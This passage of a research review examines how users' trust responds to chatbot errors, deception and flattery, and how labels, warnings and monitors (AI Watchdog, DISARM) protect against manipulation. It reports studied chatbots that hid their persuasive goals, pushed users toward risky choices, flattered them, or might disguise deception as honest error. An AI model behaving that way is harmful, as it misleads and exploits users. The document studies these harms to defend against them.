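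The explanations may have contributed to the difference. The chatbot explained the wrong time by saying it hadn't accounted for a time zone, which suggests a limited problem that it has now fixed. It explained the invented article by saying that it generates answers from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification", which is more worrying because it gives Alice a reason to doubt the replacement article too. A frank explanation can help users calibrate their trust by giving them a reason to remain doubtful.

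The experiment can't show how much any apology repaired trust, because every conversation included one and participants were choosing between replies to somebody else. The researchers picked mistakes that a user could plausibly detect, which excluded flattery. None of the three mistakes involved deliberate deception.

Research on robots suggests that trust may be harder to repair after deliberate deception than after a mistake. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes studies in which an apology helped when people attributed a robot's error to a lack of competence. Explanations that blamed external factors repaired trust best, and those that cited a lack of integrity repaired it least. People can still believe that a robot meant well when it apologizes for incompetence, but an admission of dishonesty gives them reason to doubt the apology too.

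Other robot studies compared ways of repairing trust. According to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), combining an apology with an explanation is among the most effective. In one experiment, promising to do better increased trust more than a simple explanation did. But according to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair, and apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. Denying fault can be worse than attempting no repair. A chatbot that promises never to invent another reference, and then does, may therefore lose more trust than one that only apologised before repeating the mistake.

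Users can react differently to a mistake and a deliberate deception only if they can tell them apart. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues could not, even after feedback showed them that the chatbot was repeatedly wrong.

A deceptive chatbot can therefore apologise for a mistake and get the forgiveness that people give to honest errors. In the week-long friendship experiment by Gressel and colleagues, the AI agent did much the same when it apologised for being forgetful, and its human partners believed it.

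### A chatbot that corrects itself

The way users learn of an error also affects their trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and shared its own supposed tastes in food. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After some more small talk, participants received a correction from either a web page, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or Drew itself.

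| Source of correction | Fall in belief in the false claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

(Participants used seven-point scales.)

All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by similar amounts, but participants trusted Drew about 0.6 standard deviations more when it corrected itself. Many saw this as a sign of honesty or an ability to learn, and one said that being wrong on a small scale made the chatbot "feel more real".

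When some participants learned of the error from a source other than Drew, they saw the whole conversation differently and held Drew's earlier friendliness against it. One participant in the expert group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". Another thought Drew had seemed credible only because it was so pleasant.

Friendliness may also have made Drew's own correction more persuasive. In the self-correction group, participants who reported sharing more about themselves changed their belief more, with a moderate correlation of 0.38. The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. Sen and Lee conclude that a bond with a chatbot makes its corrections more effective, but the same bond could presumably also make people more likely to accept false claims from it.

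Sen and Lee also conclude that self-correction was the only method that didn't damage Drew's credibility. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because every group used a version of Drew that made an error. Self-correction may only have limited the damage, and some participants in that group said their trust hadn't fully recovered. The tests appear to cover only 102 of the 120 participants, which could distort the comparison if people dropped out of the groups for different reasons.

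Another possible explanation is that participants rewarded whichever chatbot challenged the false claim with evidence. In the self-correction group this was Drew, and in the expert group it was Dr. Kerry, who earned the higher ratings, at 5.29 for trustworthiness and 5.59 for expertise. To test this, researchers could have a web page correct Drew's error and then have Drew explain an unrelated topic.

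It isn't clear that the extra trust was deserved. Drew made the same error in every group, and users can't infer much from one correction about how many other errors a chatbot leaves uncorrected. A chatbot that finds its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, so some extra trust is reasonable. But a company could exploit this by having its chatbot admit trivial mistakes but not serious ones.

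### Trust in the chatbot, its maker and AI in general

Exposing a chatbot's deception or error can affect users' trust in that chatbot, in the company behind it or in AI generally. The experiment with Drew measured only trust in the chatbot, which was lower when someone else exposed the error than when Drew did.

Experiments from 2023 examined trust in companies that use chatbots. In the first, 155 people read about a business whose customer-service chatbot sounded exactly like a human on the phone. Some read that the company told callers about the chatbot, some read that it didn't, and the rest read nothing about disclosure. Those who read that it didn't tell callers thought the company less ethical than either of the other groups did. They also trusted it less than the group who read that it did, but not significantly less than the group who read nothing about disclosure. That last group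 may have assumed that a company using such a realistic voice wouldn't tell callers.

In a second experiment, people playing employees of a company that hid its chatbot trusted their employer less than participants in the other two groups did. They also considered the instruction to deceive customers unethical and were more likely to say they would leave. In a further experiment, professional recruiters trusted a job applicant less and offered about a sixth less pay if the applicant's previous employer had hidden its chatbot. Participants in these experiments only read about the deception. Real customers might react more angrily, or might not care as long as the chatbot had solved their problem.

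Trust in AI as a whole can also fall. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) concludes from two experiments that people judge all AIs for the bad behaviour of one. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants' belief that AI in general is honest about its intentions dropped by about half a point after a debriefing about manipulative advice.

Part of such a fall in trust may come from learning that deception is possible, whether or not it has happened. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), people rated their trust in displays that automated vehicles use to communicate with people nearby. Those who knew that a display might deceive them trusted it less, even when it didn't. Some respondents reacted similarly when Ryser and colleagues showed them a chatbot error.

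People who didn't know that chatbots could mislead them in this way have reason to trust AI in general somewhat less once they find out. But experimenters often instruct a chatbot to deceive, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how often other chatbots do so. People who trust every chatbot less after one such experience also become more cautious with honest ones, and they lose out if those chatbots' answers are good.

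Behaviour may change less than these ratings do. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books a chatbot had been paid to promote, the share of people keeping their chosen book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Those who kept their book may have distrusted the chatbot but still wanted the book.

If users trust only the offending chatbot or its maker less, they have a reason to switch to a rival, which gives the rival a reason to be honest. But if they conclude that all chatbots are equally dishonest, switching seems pointless and honesty earns a company little. Zhan's survey shows that many people use ChatGPT less after it misleads them, but not whether they switch to another chatbot, go back to a search engine or do the work themselves.

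## Whether labels, warnings and detection tools protect users

Finding out about a deception afterwards doesn't undo a decision the user has made, so lawmakers and researchers have looked for ways to protect people before or during a conversation. The simplest is a label that identifies a chatbot as AI, and the most elaborate is a second AI system that comments on the first one's replies.

### AI labels and disclosures of intent

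Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether a label disclosing this makes a chatbot less persuasive in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They asked 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom to each rate one of 60 policies. Each participant then had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of a campaign, and rated the policy again.

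All participants used the same chatbot, which had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no label, a prominent AI label, or that label plus a disclosure of the chatbot's intent. The disclosure stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

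| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | Openly disagreed during the chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label and disclosure of intent | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect of much more than two points. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it afterwards, but they already knew what it disclosed. In the group without a label, 98% knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. A label could still matter when people believe they are talking to a person, as participants did in the week-long friendship experiment by Gressel and colleagues.

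Disclosing the chatbot's intent cut its influence by about half. People who saw the disclosure rated the conversation as more manipulative and reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads, but they weren't significantly angrier. They also sent slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they didn't resist by cutting the conversation short.

Smaller shifts don't necessarily show better judgement. The chatbot argued mainly with evidence, and people who knew its goal may have dismissed sound arguments along with weak ones. Some may also have reported less change because they didn't want to look easily persuaded. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in an earlier study, so knowing the chatbot's goal would probably reduce the shift by fewer points on other subjects.

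Disclosing the chatbot's instructions also made participants find the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it. Campaigns therefore have little reason to disclose their intent voluntarily, and some reason to describe it misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### General warnings

A warning may help even if it doesn't reveal a chatbot's instructions, which outsiders rarely know. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments with 3,208 Americans. A chatbot tried to change participants' views on housing or another political topic, usually by arguing against what they already thought. Some participants first read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side of an issue.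 In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

The researchers estimate that the warnings reduced changes of opinion by 48%, and they found no added benefit from naming the chatbot's side. The 48% is an average of the percentage reductions across topics. The warnings reduced the shift by an average of 2.06 points, while people without a warning shifted by an average of 8.42 points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a reduction of only about a quarter, but that isn't a proper estimate either, because the two averages weight the topics differently. The warnings clearly reduced the chatbot's influence, but they may not have halved it.

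A longer lesson can also work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), AI persuasion had less effect on participants after they spent about 15 minutes playing the role of a language model in training.

Warnings have been less successful against flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no banner, and others saw one of three:

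- The first identified the chatbot as AI.
- The second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less inclined to use it again. But none of the banners significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Users also felt just as understood and cared for. Everyone used the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

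A user warned that a political chatbot may be one-sided can resist by keeping the opinion they already hold, but a user warned about flattery has to doubt their own opinion, without knowing from the banner whether they are wrong in that instance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may also accept that flattery affects others but doubt that it affects them.

### Alerts during a conversation

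A warning at the start of a chat doesn't show which replies deserve suspicion. The tool in *AI Watchdog* tries to flag them with an animated dog that sits beside the chat and barks at suspect replies. A separate language model classifier checks each reply for flattery, brand bias, claims to human experience, unrequested topics and harmful advice. The alert identifies the suspected problem and prompts the user to think again, without recommending a choice.

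In one study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation about social media. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed instructions to manipulate the user. Some participants received alerts, which some could dismiss and others had to answer in writing. Other participants received only a briefing about manipulation before they started, in some cases with a writing exercise.

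The experiment measured recognition and resistance separately. For recognition, participants could click an icon to flag any reply that seemed manipulative. For resistance, the researchers recorded how often participants chose what a manipulative reply had recommended.

| Protection | Manipulative replies flagged | Choices that followed the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
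| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Four in five participants flagged none of the manipulative replies, and no form of protection significantly increased flagging. However, dismissible alerts reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, the only statistically significant reduction. In one choice, half of the unprotected group picked a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative, compared with 13% of the group with these alerts.

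The results don't establish that users resisted manipulation without recognising it, because someone who has just seen the dog bark at a reply has little reason to flag it again. There is somewhat better evidence that users recognised manipulation but didn't resist it. Participants flagged claims to human experience more often than any other tactic (14%) but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. People who did better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged more replies but complied about as often as everyone else. These comparisons were exploratory, and a more direct test would compare each person's choices after replies they had flagged with their choices after replies they hadn't.

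Compliance wasn't always a mistake, because a manipulative reply can still contain a good suggestion. A compliment doesn't make the advice after it worse, and a user may reasonably visit a bakery that a chatbot recommends while ignoring its invented memory of the place. The compliance rate covers only choices that followed manipulative replies, so it doesn't show whether alerts helped people recognize manipulation or just made them less likely to follow any suggestion.

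The researchers had expected alerts that required a written reply to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced overreliance on AI in some simpler tasks. They found no sign of a benefit. But each group had only 30 people, and the two kinds of alert didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply makes alerts worse.

### Explaining the tactics and the motive

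DISARM, the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gives users much more information. In the experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic about which they were relatively unsure. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM, which worked as follows:

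1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social).
2. From then on, a small tag appeared below each manipulative reply.
3. Users who clicked on a reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them and the hidden incentive it might serve.
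4. A summary in the style of a nutrition label showed how many replies had used such tactics and listed the tactics and incentives found so far.

Without DISARM, participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Confidence in those beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

DISARM also lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot. On seven-point scales, they rated its good intentions at 3.51, compared with 5.02 in the other group, and its ethics at 2.81, compared with 4.59. The groups differed less on its capability, which they rated at 4.09 and 5.09, so people seem to have doubted its motives more than its competence.

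The researchers then revealed the hidden goal to everyone and asked them to rate the advice again.

| Rating of the advice (1–7) | Ordinary chat, before and after debriefing | DISARM, before and after debriefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| Intend to act on it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

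People who learned the truth only at the end still had a higher opinion of the advice than DISARM users had before the debriefing. An early warning therefore seems to have lowered opinions more than a late one. Part of this gap may exist because people like to keep their answers consistent.

Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. Most of the declines were similar across the groups, but belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 among DISARM users and hardly changed in the other group (4.60 to 4.54). The researchers attribute the general loss of trust to interacting with a manipulative chatbot, but they measured trust after the debriefing, which may have caused much of the loss.

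It's hard to tell how much the explanations contributed to the 78% reduction, because no group saw only the opening notice, and the political experiments suggest that a simple warning can have a considerable effect. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, so DISARM users who pushed back would have faced less pressure, whereas a real manipulator might have pressed harder.

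DISARM users showed no resistance in 40.5% of the 1,927 messages that researchers classified. They disputed the content of the advice in 28.4% and confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6%. Users who more often went along with the chatbot tended to move further towards its goal, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

### False alarms

The interface in DISARM took its labels from the tactic and incentive that the chatbot chose before writing each reply, whereas an outside tool would have only the text. When the researchers had a language model label 100 replies from text alone, it hardly agreed with two human coders (scores of 0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance). The coders agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49), so people may not share a clear standard for a classifier to learn.

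The classifier in *AI Watchdog* worked from text and did better, perhaps because its definitions closely matched the researchers' instructions to the chatbot. For people who could dismiss its alerts, it caught an average of 8.7 of the 10 manipulative replies and raised 4.1 false alarms on the other 18. About a third of its alerts were therefore false, even though more than a third of the replies were meant to manipulate.

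The share of false alarms would rise sharply if manipulation were rarer. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative and the classifier performs as it did in the experiment:

correct alarms = 10 × 0.87 ≈ 9

false alarms = 990 × (4.1 ÷ 18) ≈ 225

Only about one alarm in 26 would be right. A few of the experiment's "false" alarms may have been justified, because human coders found manipulation in 2% of the replies that weren't meant to contain any, but this hardly changes the result. People tend to tune out repeated warnings, so a user who sees 25 false alarms for every real one may well ignore the real one too. Someone who trusts the tool could wrongly take the absence of an alarm as proof that a reply is honest.

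### Distrust and effort

Even an accurate warning can make people distrust good advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with more detailed cards about the risks of language models. The 500 participants then looked at sample conversations about health. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards written specifically about health lowered it more than general ones. But the cards didn't make participants more confident about deciding when to rely on AI.

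Compared with the disclaimer alone, the cards made participants with more knowledge of AI more confident and those who dislike effortful thinking less confident. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved, and some people may have been right to be less confident. The cards also didn't change people's preference for AI over a search engine when they wanted emotional companionship, even though flattery may be especially tempting in that situation.

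The political warnings had no significant effect on trust in generative AI, which is more encouraging. But Orchinik and Rand tested them only on chatbots that were trying to persuade. Neither their experiments nor the DISARM and intent-disclosure experiments gave the same warning to users of an honest, balanced chatbot, so they don't show whether warned users would still accept good advice.

Helping users judge individual answers may cause less general distrust. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback on accuracy helped students tell good advisers from bad ones, but whoever gives the feedback has to know the right answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested an alternative for people who can't check an answer themselves, which is to show them points both for and against it. This minimised misplaced trust, and people remained good at detecting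 wrong answers. Showing them the model's reasoning or an explanation of its answer could make errors harder to spot.

Checking also takes effort that many users would rather avoid. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Respondents in that study disliked notices that focused on AI's mistakes, though many wanted to know how often AI is wrong and exactly how to check its answers. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents were neutral on average about whether they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

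Too much detail can also put people off. An early version of DISARM had a permanent side panel listing every tactic and incentive, but the 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel. They found the tags below the replies more useful because these required no extra work.

### Trusting a second AI

A monitoring tool can influence people too. In *AI Watchdog*, alerts changed people's choices but did not increase their reported awareness of manipulation. The researchers warn that whoever controls a monitor could use alerts to steer users for their own benefit. For example, a shopping site could have its monitor flag recommendations for rival products but not for its own.

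A monitor also has to read every message. In a survey the researchers cite, 82% of users considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. In the Watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to comply and reported less awareness of manipulation, so a company with access to many conversations might be able to identify which users are easiest to steer. The researchers recommend independent audits and a classifier that runs on the user's own device. Their prototype ran on their own server, though it used an openly available model that could run on a user's device.

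Protective tools could also encourage people to continue conversations they should leave. The DISARM paper calls this risk a "protective honeypot": a tool exposes manipulation but implies that it is safe to keep talking. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether warned users would have switched to another chatbot or asked a person if they had been free to leave sooner.

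### Use with ordinary chatbots

Researchers instructed chatbots to persuade, flatter or manipulate, then used them to test DISARM, the Watchdog alerts, the disclosure of intent, and the warnings about persuasion and flattery. Commercial chatbots can mislead people without being instructed to. If a chatbot flatters users because its training rewarded approval, there may be no hidden plan for an interface like DISARM to reveal, and publishing the chatbot's instructions wouldn't expose the problem.

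A monitor would then have to judge from the text whether praise is deserved or a recommendation is fair. Even the experienced teachers in the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues often disagreed about excessive praise. A trial with ordinary chatbots would need to count both the misleading replies a tool missed and the good advice users rejected because of a false alarm.
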